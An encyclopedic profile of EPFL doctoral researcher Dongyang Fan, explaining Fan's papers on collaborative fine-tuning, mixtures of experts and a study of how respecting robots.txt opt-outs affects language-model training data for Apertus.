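# Dongyang Fan: doctoral research at EPFL on collaborative learning and the data used to train language models

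## Career, laboratory and collaborators

Dongyang Fan (范冬阳) is a doctoral researcher in machine learning at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Fan works in the Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory under Martin Jaggi and studies how to train large language models (LLMs). LLMs, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

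Fan's early papers were mostly about collaborative learning, in which several participants improve their models together without pooling their raw data. Since 2025, most of Fan's work has been about the text used to train language models. The best-known paper is a 2025 study of what a model loses when its developers leave out websites that don't let crawlers collect their pages for AI training. The study supported data preparation for Apertus, the open language models that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released in September 2025.

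### Doctorate and internships

Fan's personal homepage listed Fan as a "4th-year PhD student" in June 2026, which puts the start of the doctorate in 2022 or 2023. EPFL's profile of Jaggi still included Fan among the current doctoral students in May 2026. Neither page mentions a thesis defence, a later post or Fan's earlier degrees.

Researchers in machine learning publish mainly at refereed conferences, often after posting a preprint, so those dates make up most of the timeline.

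| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | First two preprints with Jaggi |
| 2023 | First paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences |
| 2024 | Papers at AAAI, a general AI conference, and at COLM, a conference on language modelling |
| 2025 | Papers at ICML, COLM and NeurIPS; the COLM paper receives an oral presentation |
| January 2026 | ICLR accepts a paper; internship at DatologyAI in the United States begins |
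| May 2026 | Internship at NVIDIA in Switzerland begins |

At DatologyAI, a company that selects and improves training data for other firms' models, Fan worked on synthetic mathematics data, which is mathematical text that one model writes to train another. At NVIDIA, whose chips run much of the world's AI training, Fan worked on evaluating and analyzing LLMs.

Fan has reviewed submissions for ICLR (2023 and 2025), NeurIPS (2024 and 2025) and COLM (2025), and NeurIPS named Fan a top reviewer in 2025. Student projects that Fan supervised led to one COLM paper and one oral presentation at a COLM workshop. The COLM paper is probably the 2024 paper on collaborative fine-tuning, since its first author, Nicolas Wagner, is on EPFL's list of the laboratory's former master's students.

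dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, lists two older papers under the same name. A 2019 article in Chinese covers dividing images into regions, and a 2021 paper estimates wind speed from marine radar images. Fan's homepage omits both, and none of their co-authors appears on the later papers. Such bibliographies easily merge people who share a name, so the two papers should not count as Fan's without further proof.

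### The laboratory and the main co-authors

Jaggi is an associate professor with a master's degree in mathematics and a 2011 doctorate in machine learning and optimization, both from ETH Zurich. After the doctorate, Jaggi held research posts at ETH Zurich, the Simons Institute in Berkeley and École Polytechnique in Paris. Optimization, the second half of the laboratory's name, is the mathematics of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. Jaggi teaches a course on the subject at EPFL, with an emphasis on algorithms for large datasets.

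Jaggi's profile listed ten doctoral students in May 2026. One of them, Simin Fan, shares Dongyang Fan's surname, so anyone searching for the laboratory's papers by author could confuse the two.

Fan's homepage lists eleven papers with individually named authors, plus the Apertus report, which Fan worked on as a member of the pretraining team. Fan is first or joint first author of nine of the eleven papers, and Jaggi is a co-author of a partly different set of nine.

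Vinko Sabolčec wrote a master's thesis in the laboratory and stayed on as a doctoral student. Sabolčec is the second author of the opt-out study and of Fan's first paper on metadata, and is therefore Fan's closest collaborator on training data.

Antoine Bosselut and Imanol Schlag, two senior researchers from outside the laboratory, also co-authored the opt-out study. Bosselut is a professor in EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences and works on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Schlag is a research scientist at the ETH AI Center in Zurich. According to a biography from SUPSI, the university of applied sciences of southern Switzerland, Schlag earned a doctorate in Lugano under Jürgen Schmidhuber, has done research at Meta, Google and Microsoft, and works on open language models and new designs for neural networks. Schlag, Bosselut and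 Jaggi jointly lead Apertus, as CSCS (2026) reported when version 1.5 came out in July 2026.

Other co-authors belong to particular strands of the work:

- Bettina Messmer, a doctoral student in the same laboratory, was joint first author with Fan of two papers on mixtures of experts. These are models with several sub-networks and a router that decides which of them handle each token.
- Sai Praneeth Karimireddy took a doctorate under Jaggi and now teaches at the University of Southern California. The joint papers concern prices for training data and the use of metadata.
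- Maksym Andriushchenko worked with Fan on a 2026 test of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact.

### How a language model is trained

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Switzerland is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Bern". To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

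The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the network, often billions of them. They start out random, and training sets them. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T, the usual measure of error is the average loss

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all T positions and p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, its contribution to the loss is about 0.69. At one in a hundred the contribution is about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch of text.

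Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of this process and uses general text, much of it from the web. During this stage, the model learns grammar, facts and whatever else helps it predict the next token. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as medical notes or one person's messages. Because it starts from a pretrained model, it needs far less computation.

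Researchers then compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many consist of multiple-choice questions. With four options, blind guessing earns about 25%, so a score of 30% is weak. A model with a low loss can still score poorly on a benchmark, because the loss averages over every token in the text and the benchmark may depend on a few rare facts.

The difference in computation between the two stages determines what a university group can study. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size that Fan and colleagues used in the opt-out study, that is nine billion operations per token, or about 9 × 10²⁰ for a modest corpus of 100 billion tokens. To learn what a body of text contributes, a researcher has to pretrain one model with it and another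 without it, both from random parameters, and keep everything else the same, because there is no reliable way to remove the text's influence from a finished model.

### The Swiss AI Initiative and Alps

The Swiss AI Initiative, which EPFL and ETH Zurich launched in December 2023, made such experiments practical for Fan's group. The initiative aimed to train new LLMs that are transparent and satisfy legal, ethical and scientific criteria, according to the EPFL AI Center's launch statement, *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*. Jan Hesthaven, then EPFL's provost, said that everyone should be able to understand how the models were trained and on what data. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, wanted science to lead the field "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". Those companies owned most of the scarce computing power that large models require.

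The initiative addressed that scarcity with Alps, a supercomputer that CSCS runs in Lugano. Alps contains 10,752 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines a conventional processor with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI training. It ranked sixth in the world in June 2024, before it reached full size, according to ETH Zurich's *'Alps' supercomputer inaugurated* (2024). Alps officially opened on 14 September 2024.

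The initiative had ten million GPU hours on Alps for its first twelve months, equal to about 39 days of the whole machine's time. For 2026 it planned to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, with two calls a year for projects that need more than 500,000 hours each and smaller grants available on an ongoing basis. Applicants need at least one key participant from a Swiss institution and must aim to produce something that others can use openly.

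In October 2024 the two universities founded the Swiss National AI Institute to run the initiative. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, set aside 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its announcement *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. According to the same announcement, the institute was tasked with developing Switzerland's first national foundation model for language, a large general model that others can adapt to their own uses. More than 800 researchers from over ten Swiss institutions now contribute expertise, including about 70 professors who focus on AI. Jaggi sits on the steering committee, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*.

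This gave a doctoral student in Jaggi's laboratory both access to GPUs and a research question. A public body that promises to respect legal and ethical limits has to decide which web pages it may train on, and it needs to know how that decision will affect its models. The opt-out study examined this effect. The Swiss AI Initiative's page for the project describes it as part of the effort to create compliant training data for Swiss models, and credits a CSCS grant of computing time on Alps.

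### How the research subject changed

According to the preprint dates in dblp, one of Fan's two papers of May 2023 was on collaborative learning and the other on a technique that keeps neural networks from fitting their training data too closely. In February 2024 Fan turned to the design of mixtures of experts, and in April to language models that several users fine-tune together. A paper of September 2024 combined these two lines of research. Up to that point, the work on language models for users' own devices was still based on the older assumption from collaborative learning that each participant holds some private data and wants a better model.

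Two preprints from April 2025 dealt with data owners. One was the opt-out study, and the other was about how to price training data. Work on metadata, the facts about a document that can accompany its text in pretraining, followed in May 2025 and continued into 2026. A 2025 workshop paper returned to mixtures of experts, with sub-networks for different time periods. The hallucination test of 2026 is for checking finished models, whereas the earlier work was about training.

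The gap between September 2024 and April 2025 coincides with the opening of Alps and the founding of the national institute. The dates alone are weak evidence of a connection, but the opt-out study used an Alps grant and contributed to the Swiss data effort, so the initiative explains at least that part of the change. The data-pricing paper has no such link to the initiative, and Fan was its only author from EPFL.

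By June 2026, Fan's homepage listed research interests under the heading of data-efficient and responsible language modelling. They still included mixtures of experts but no longer collaborative learning.

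## Training models together without sharing data

Collaborative learning is meant for participants whose data are private and who each have too little to train a good model alone, such as hospitals with patient records or phone users whose typing history could improve their keyboards' suggestions. The usual method is federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a server. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back for the next round. The basic version is called federated averaging, or FedAvg.

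Averaging models works best when the participants' data are similar. If one phone user writes in French and another in German, the averaged model may suit each of them less well than a model trained only on their own data. A participant with wrongly labelled data also makes the average worse for everyone. Between 2023 and 2025, Fan co-wrote three papers on alternatives to simple averaging. In two, participants choose whose contributions to use, and in the latest, they share only part of the model.

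### Agreeing on predictions

FedAvg requires everyone to use the same type of model, because parameters from different designs don't correspond to each other. Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, avoided this by having participants exchange predictions instead. Each participant has its own labelled data and its own model, and all of them hold the same set of unlabelled examples. A round has four steps:

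1. Each participant runs its model on the shared examples and sends the predicted class probabilities to all the others.
2. Each participant i computes a trust weight wᵢⱼ for every participant j, itself included.
3. Participant i averages the predictions ŷⱼ with these weights to get provisional labels, or pseudo-labels: ψᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ ŷⱼ.
4. Participant i trains its model to minimize the error on its own data plus λ times the disagreement with ψᵢ on the shared examples. In the experiments λ was 0.5.

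The correct labels of the shared examples are unknown, so each participant compares the others' predictions with its own. The weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to the cosine similarity of i's and j's predicted probabilities, averaged over the shared examples, with examples on which i's model is confident counting for more. Each participant then scales its weights to add up to 1. The scheme follows a 1974 model by Morris DeGroot, in which a panel of experts reaches agreement by repeatedly moving towards the opinions of colleagues they trust.

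The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the paper. Participants A, B and C classify one shared photo of a cat as "cat" or "dog". C is unreliable because most of its training labels are wrong.

| Participant | Predicted probability of "cat" | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Pseudo-label for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
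| C | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

A's predictions have a cosine similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.99 with B's and 0.35 with C's. These add up to 2.34, so A's trust in C is 0.35/2.34, or 0.15. (With a single photo, the adjustment for confidence cancels out.) Equal weights would have given all three a pseudo-label of 0.63, so C distorts the pseudo-labels of A and B less than it would in a plain average.

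If every model matched its pseudo-label exactly, the next round would give 0.66, 0.66 and 0.65, and the three would settle at about 0.66, barely better than 0.63. C's prediction moves towards the others' in the first round, so C regains trust while its prediction is still poor. In real training, the participants' own labelled data also shape their models, which helps keep the reliable ones from shifting towards poor predictions.

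Fan and colleagues proved that the predictions on the shared examples always converge to a consensus under three conditions. The models must be flexible enough to fit their training data perfectly, the same input must have the same label probabilities for every participant, and all trust weights must be positive, with each participant's weights adding up to 1. Each new prediction is then a weighted average of all the old ones, with no weight at zero, so the differences shrink from round to round. The agreed labels may still be wrong, and the models may still differ on other inputs. Fan and colleagues also showed that if a single participant has poor data, and it receives the least trust both from each of the others and in total, it will have the least influence on the consensus. C meets both conditions in the first round of the example.

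The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photos in 10 and 100 classes, split unevenly among ten participants. They also used images of skin lesions from six hospitals. On CIFAR-10, participants who trained alone reached an accuracy of 47.5%. FedAvg reached 54.2%, and the best of three refined federated methods reached 57.8%. Exchanging predictions raised accuracy to 61.2% with trust weights and 61.8% with equal weights. When two participants had entirely false labels, trust weights worked better than equal ones. The remaining participants reached 60.8% with trust weights and 59.6% with equal weights, and on the skin lesions 26.9% and 24.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from exchanging predictions, and the trust weights added one or two percentage points when some participants had bad data.

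These figures may overstate how well the method would work in practice. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy on the same shared examples that the participants had labelled together, and new images could be harder. They also built the shared set from equal contributions by all participants, including 50 images from each hospital, but real hospitals may be unable to release even those. The method assumes that participants are honest, and its guarantee of consensus fails when some models are too simple to fit the data.

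Predictions on shared examples reveal less private information than parameters do, but they still reveal some. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) attacked related methods in which participants send their predictions to a server. The server could estimate the mix of labels in a participant's private data and test whether that data included a particular example. According to *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026), a server can also infer a participant's private model from such outputs. Fan's method has no server, but every participant receives everyone else's predictions and could attempt similar attacks. Fan and colleagues acknowledged the leakage and proposed future work on differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individual records.

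### Choosing partners for language models

*Personalized Collaborative Fine-Tuning for On-Device Large Language Models* (Wagner, Fan and Jaggi, 2024) applies the idea of trust to language models. The participants do exchange parameters, but only a few, because they fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix. A 768 by 768 matrix has almost 590,000 entries, while a rank-4 LoRA module for it has 6,144. In the experiments, the modules made up 0.47% of the model's parameters.

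In each round, every participant j computes an update Δθⱼ to its LoRA parameters and sends it to all the others. Participant i then combines the updates with its own trust weights, θᵢ ← θᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Δθⱼ, where η sets the size of the step. Wagner and colleagues compared three ways to set the weights:

- Weight similarity gives more trust to participants whose LoRA parameters point in a similar direction.
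- Validation performance gives more trust to participants whose models predict i's held-out text well.
- Prediction similarity gives more trust to participants whose models make similar predictions on a shared text, much as in the 2023 method.

The base model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, already small and dated in 2024. Four to nine participants had news articles, Wikipedia text in French, Italian and German, or a mix of Java code and English Wikipedia. The table gives the test perplexity (lower is better) when each participant's text came from a single category. In the last row, the weights came from the true categories, which participants would not normally know.

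| Method | News | Wikipedia, three languages | Code and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 28.67 | 40.24 | 17.56 |
| FedAvg | 32.08 | 53.23 | 16.68 |
| Weight similarity | 31.93 | 49.34 | 16.84 |
| Validation performance | 28.29 | 37.20 | 16.22 |
| Prediction similarity | 28.72 | 36.92 | 16.23 |
| True categories | 28.08 | 35.96 | 16.20 |

FedAvg did much worse than training alone on the three languages, the failure that motivated the work. The method based on validation performance did best on news, the one based on prediction similarity did best on Wikipedia, and the two tied on code. When each participant had text from two categories, the best methods for news and Wikipedia stayed the same, and prediction similarity led on code. On news in the single-category test, prediction similarity did no better than training alone, so the paper's description of both methods as consistently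 better than the baselines is slightly too strong. Prediction similarity was at a disadvantage on news because the researchers had ChatGPT write the shared text, as the news collection was too small to supply one.

Weight similarity failed because the participants' LoRA parameters were almost equally far apart, whatever text each participant had trained on. The method therefore gave all participants nearly equal weight and behaved much like FedAvg. The differences between the models showed only in their predictions.

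Wagner and colleagues favoured prediction similarity partly for its efficiency. With N participants, it requires only N model evaluations, while validation performance requires N². The predictions took up 40.2 MB per round, but keeping only the largest values reduced this to 0.56 MB, compared with 2.4 MB for the LoRA updates. The researchers measured only next-token prediction, gave every participant the same architecture and did not test the methods against hostile participants.

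LoRA modules can reveal information about their training data despite their small size. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested whether attackers could tell if a given text had been in a model's fine-tuning data. Even with cautious training settings, the attackers scored 0.775, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wagner's method sends each participant's individual updates to all the others, so an attacker inside the group would receive everyone's updates.

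### Mixtures of experts

A trust weight applies to another participant's whole model, although a French speaker and a German speaker may have some things in common and not others. To separate what participants share from what they don't, Fan turned to mixtures of experts. In such a model, some layers contain a router and several sub-networks called experts. For a token with internal representation x, the router gives each expert j a score pⱼ(x), and the layer's output is the weighted sum y = Σ pⱼ(x) Eⱼ(x), where Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j. Usually only the one or two experts with the highest scores run, so the model can have many parameters without using all of them for every token.

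In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024), Fan, Messmer and Jaggi trained small mixture-of-experts models from scratch. With four experts, two of which handled each token, the model reached a perplexity of 9.91 on multilingual Wikipedia, slightly better than the 10.07 of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. Routing whole passages instead of single tokens worsened perplexity to 10.67, but the experts specialized by topic only under this routing, and only weakly. A router frozen at its random starting values did about as well as a trained one, because the rest of the network adapted to it. Limited computing power restricted the study to single runs at GPT-2 scale. A later theoretical paper, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), attributes the benefit of such models to how well routing matches their capacity to the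 complexity of different inputs.

### Shared and local experts

*On-Device Collaborative Language Modeling via a Mixture of Generalists and Specialists* (Fan, Messmer and colleagues, 2025) combines the two lines of work in a method named CoMiGS, whose experts are LoRA modules. After each round of training, a trusted server averages one expert, the generalist, across all participants. The other experts, called specialists, stay on the participant's device, as does the router. For each token, the router sets how much the model relies on the generalist's common knowledge and how much on the specialists' knowledge of the participant's own data.

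CoMiGS trains the experts on the participant's training set and the router on a smaller validation set, which represents what the participant wants the model to do next. It updates the router only once every 30 steps, for ten steps at a time. The router has few parameters and little data to learn from, so more frequent updates would make it overfit, or fit the peculiarities of its data. Using separate text lets the router adjust when the participant's topics have changed since the training data were collected.

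Fan and colleagues proved that this alternation converges if both sets of text share an optimal solution and each update brings different starting points closer together. It is natural to assume a shared optimum when the two texts are alike. The assumption is harder to justify when topics have shifted, although Fan and colleagues argue that very large models satisfy it anyway.

The tests used four participants and two models, GPT-2 and the newer Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In most tests, each participant trained and was tested on one type of text. In the news tests, each trained on one topic and was tested on a mixture of all four. The code, scientific papers, books and forum posts came from SlimPajama. Texts such as video transcripts and public tenders came from Common Corpus, and patents came from another source. The table again shows test perplexity.

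| Method | Wikipedia, four languages (GPT-2) | SlimPajama (GPT-2) | News (GPT-2) | Common Corpus (Llama) | News (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 54.38 | 26.95 | 41.46 | 20.19 | 19.96 |
| FedAvg | 58.80 | 23.27 | 31.84 | 21.95 | 15.86 |
| Validation performance (Wagner and colleagues) | 54.53 | 26.99 | 32.25 | 19.65 | 16.84 |
| CoMiGS, two specialists | 46.36 | 22.51 | 35.81 | 18.46 | 18.03 |
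| CoMiGS, two generalists | 58.31 | 21.36 | 31.18 | 20.18 | 15.41 |
| CoMiGS, one of each | 47.19 | 21.79 | 33.53 | 18.37 | 16.31 |

The combination of one generalist and one specialist came first in only one of the five tests, and FedAvg beat it on both news tests. But it was never far behind the best CoMiGS version, whereas two specialists did poorly on mixed news and two generalists did poorly on separate languages. A participant who doesn't know in advance which situation applies therefore has good reason to choose the combination.

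Collaboration was not always the source of the improvement. The version with two specialists, in which participants exchange nothing, did best on Wikipedia. Much of the gain came from updating the router on separate text. When Fan and colleagues instead updated it on fresh batches of training text, the combined version's perplexity rose to 50.86 on Wikipedia and to 25.45 on SlimPajama, where FedAvg did better.

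Devices of unequal capacity can hold different numbers of specialists, because only the generalist has to match across participants. Fan and colleagues compared this design with HetLoRA and FlexLoRA, two methods that vary the rank of the LoRA modules. When two participants had two experts and two had four, CoMiGS reached a perplexity of 46.48 on Wikipedia, against 57.76 for the better configuration of HetLoRA and 75 or more for FlexLoRA. HetLoRA did best on mixed news, again because a fully shared model suited that test.

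Extra specialists helped participants with plenty of text. For those with little, the generalist limited overfitting, although some overfitting remained on the easier SlimPajama texts. Kosson, Fan and Jaggi also studied overfitting in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2023). They raised an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.1% to 78.8% by adding noise that imitates the random variation between small batches of training data.

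With one expert of each kind, CoMiGS uses half as much communication as a FedAvg setup with the same number of LoRA parameters, but adds about 1.25% to the computation. Other groups have worked on similar designs. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) cites a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Lei Wang and colleagues on allocating LoRA experts in federated fine-tuning.

Keeping the specialists on the device protects what they have learned, but the generalist also learns from private text and is shared with every participant. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* that a participant with access to a jointly trained language model can recover pieces of the others' training text, and that larger models leak more. The defences they tried reduced the leakage but made the models worse. Fan and colleagues left adding noise to the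 generalist's parameters for later work and offered no guarantee against malicious participants.

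## The study of web-crawling opt-outs and its use in Apertus

Unlike participants in collaborative learning, who agree to take part, the owners of web pages usually learn only afterwards, if at all, that a language model has been trained on their text. Their main way to refuse is robots.txt, a file in which they state which automated crawlers may fetch their pages. They can ask OpenAI's crawler to stay away from the whole site with two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /", but a crawler can ignore the request.

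Many sites began adding such lines in mid-2023. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind three AI training corpora. They found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample, as summarized in Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026).

### Applying refusals to older copies

Most open training corpora come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive with web pages from as early as 2008. Its crawler, CCBot, follows the robots.txt in place when it visits a site. If a newspaper allowed all crawlers in 2015 and blocked GPTBot in 2023, its articles from 2015 are still in the archive and can end up in new training data.

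Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied robots.txt refusals from January 2025 to copies of pages crawled earlier. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English pages that a classifier had picked from Common Crawl for their educational content. They then removed every site whose robots.txt refused all crawlers ("*") or any of eleven named ones. The eleven included crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Apple and ByteDance, as well as Common Crawl's own CCBot. The compliant corpus had 8% fewer tokens than the original.

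Medicine lost the most text. Among the 50 sites with the largest losses, nine medical ones, such as WebMD and the journal publisher BioMed Central, lost about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion for six mathematics and science sites and about 1 billion for ten news sites. The overall mix of topics hardly changed, although the shares of news articles and science fell slightly and that of personal blogs rose.

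Copies of the removed text often survived on other sites. Fan and colleagues counted documents that shared a sequence of 50 units of text with nytimes.com. The filter reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

The team also released its tools on *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, a Swiss AI Initiative website. The tools include lists of more than 487,000 English and 333,000 multilingual domains that restrict AI crawlers, a checker for individual web addresses, and labels that mark each document in the FineWeb datasets as compliant or not.

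### Measuring the loss

The data compliance gap (DCG) is the difference in test performance between otherwise identical models trained with and without the opted-out data:

DCG = score of the non-compliant model − score of the compliant model.

The gap depends on the benchmark, the size of the model and the length of training, so a corpus has no single DCG.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of excluding opted-out text in two ways. The exact method is to pretrain two models from random parameters, one with the opted-out text and one without. They did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens for each. The second method needs less computation. It starts from one compliant model near the end of its training, then finishes one copy on compliant text and other copies on the same text with some opted-out documents put back. The researchers did this for the last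 10 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run and for the last 100 billion of a 1.7-trillion-token run. This method also simulates what happens when a developer obtains copyrighted text late in a project.

Neither method measures the full loss from obeying robots.txt. A site that has always blocked CCBot is missing from Common Crawl, so even the "non-compliant" model never trained on it. The compliant model also trained on just as much text, because the compliant data came to 4.5 trillion tokens and a run of 100 billion tokens could replace the excluded pages with others. A developer who needs all the available text would also have less text to train on.

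The researchers tested general knowledge with ten standard benchmarks. In one of them, Winogrande, the model has to choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, so guessing scores about 50%. The last column of the table shows the results without Winogrande, as a check on noise.

| Training data | Average of ten benchmarks | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
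| Opted-out sites removed | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| All listed news publishers also removed | 42.8 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

(The paper prints 42.6 for the last model, but its ten scores average 42.8.)

On average, the compliant model scores slightly higher across all ten benchmarks but slightly lower when one is left out. A difference that small is not meaningful, which fits the paper's conclusion that the gap in general knowledge is close to zero. Some of the benchmarks were unlikely to show a gap, though. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the two models scored 20.8 and 20.2, about the same as guessing. On the easier ARC questions in school science, where both models scored well above chance, the non-compliant model scored 70.0 and the compliant model 69.1.

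Fan and colleagues trained the third model to test what would happen if the whole news industry opted out. They removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, which reduced the tokens by about another 4%. The scores barely changed, and the same was true of scores on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time. The researchers attribute this to republished articles and other sources of the same facts. FineWeb-Edu may also have contained relatively little news, because its classifier selected for educational content.

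On Pinocchio, a benchmark that divides factual knowledge into categories, however, the compliant model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on false statements written to deceive language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables and lists are common on the scientific and biomedical sites that opted out, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They didn't test either explanation separately.

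### Medicine and the New York Times

The gap was clearest when the researchers restored opted-out documents by subject. PubMedQA consists of questions based on biomedical papers, and Pinocchio's domain-specific category covers public health and science.

| Opted-out text restored | PubMedQA, 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA, 1.7 trillion | Pinocchio domain-specific, 100 billion | Pinocchio domain-specific, 1.7 trillion |
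|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 61.4 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| News | 57.2 | 61.2 | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 57.0 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics and science | 56.6 | 61.6 | 41.6 | 45.6 |

After 1.7 trillion tokens, medical text raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the Pinocchio category score by 2.4. The other kinds of text changed the PubMedQA score by no more than 0.2 points. In the shorter run, however, the PubMedQA score fell slightly.

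The amount of restored text may explain the difference. The researchers mixed it in at its natural rate, which for medical text was about 0.2% (10 billion tokens beside 4.5 trillion others). At that rate, the final stage of the longer run would have included about 200 million medical tokens, and that of the shorter run only 20 million. A measurable effect from so little text is surprising, and because the researchers ran each mixture only once, the result could be due to chance.

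Restoring the news data had no consistent effect. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, it raised the score on changing facts from 52.8 to 54.1 but lowered the score on questions from Reuters articles from 65.1 to 64.6.

Fan and colleagues also tested how much of the New York Times the models had memorized. They sampled 12,800 articles, gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the original. They had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions based on the articles. The models in the table were trained on 100 billion tokens, starting from random parameters.

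| Measure | Non-compliant model | Compliant model |
|---|---|---|
| Longest verbatim overlap, average length | 23.11 | 21.27 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 28.9% | 27.5% |

The compliant model copied less, also with openings of 128 and 512 tokens. The loss of knowledge is much less certain. The two models' scores differ by 14 questions out of 1,000, and both are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 percentage points, as large as the difference between them. The compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens reached 30.2%, so longer training mattered at least as much as access to the newspaper.

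Fan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that compliance causes "a loss of specific knowledge derived from the publications". The numbers better fit the milder claim on the Swiss AI Initiative's project page that compliant training reduces memorization "without necessarily compromising" such knowledge.

### The recommendation and its limits

Fan and colleagues recommend that LLM developers respect robots.txt, because they found it feasible to train capable models on data collected that way. Their experiments support this for a small general-purpose model, but provide little evidence for models of the size people actually use. Larger models memorize more and learn more rare facts, so losing a source could hurt their performance more. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that their models were too small for a proper test of scientific reasoning. The gap between models that respect opt-outs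 and those that don't could also widen as more sites opt out.

Direct repetitions of the experiment are hard to find because each needs a pair of pretraining runs. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, gives an indirect hint that opt-outs may affect rare facts more. Its developers dropped 30.4% of the questions, leaving 1,855 of 2,664, because the websites cited for the answers had used the AI opt-outs of Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of the questions were so specialized that few sites might contain the answer. The share of questions dropped is much larger than the 8% of tokens that the filter removed from FineWeb-Edu, but it doesn't show that a compliant model would fail those questions, because other pages may contain the same facts.

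Another objection is that robots.txt may not reflect the site owner's wishes. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, of which between 0.7% and 3.8% opted out, depending on the country. Default settings of web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of these opt-outs. On platforms that opted out by default, 60% to 95% of sites had the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. A filter based on robots.txt therefore removes sites whose owners never made a decision, and keeps many whose owners might have opted out if asked.

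Since 2025, sites have also been able to opt out without naming any crawler, by adding a line such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to robots.txt. Lawenda attributes 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones to lines of this kind, which are common there mainly because Shoptet, an online-shop platform, made one a default in August or September 2026. A filter that looks only for crawler names would miss most of these opt-outs.

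Even perfect compliance with robots.txt would not resolve every copyright problem. If a blog copies a newspaper article and allows crawlers, the article stays in the compliant corpus even though the blogger has no right to license it. Fan and colleagues list such copies among the study's limitations and defend filtering by web address as the most practical method available.

European law leaves further questions open. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has appropriately reserved that use, such as by machine-readable means. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Courts have treated robots.txt differently, according to Lawenda's review of the case law. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine,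 while the District Court of Amsterdam found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing on an AI training dataset for 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by October. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that following it does not in itself amount to compliance with copyright law.

### Apertus

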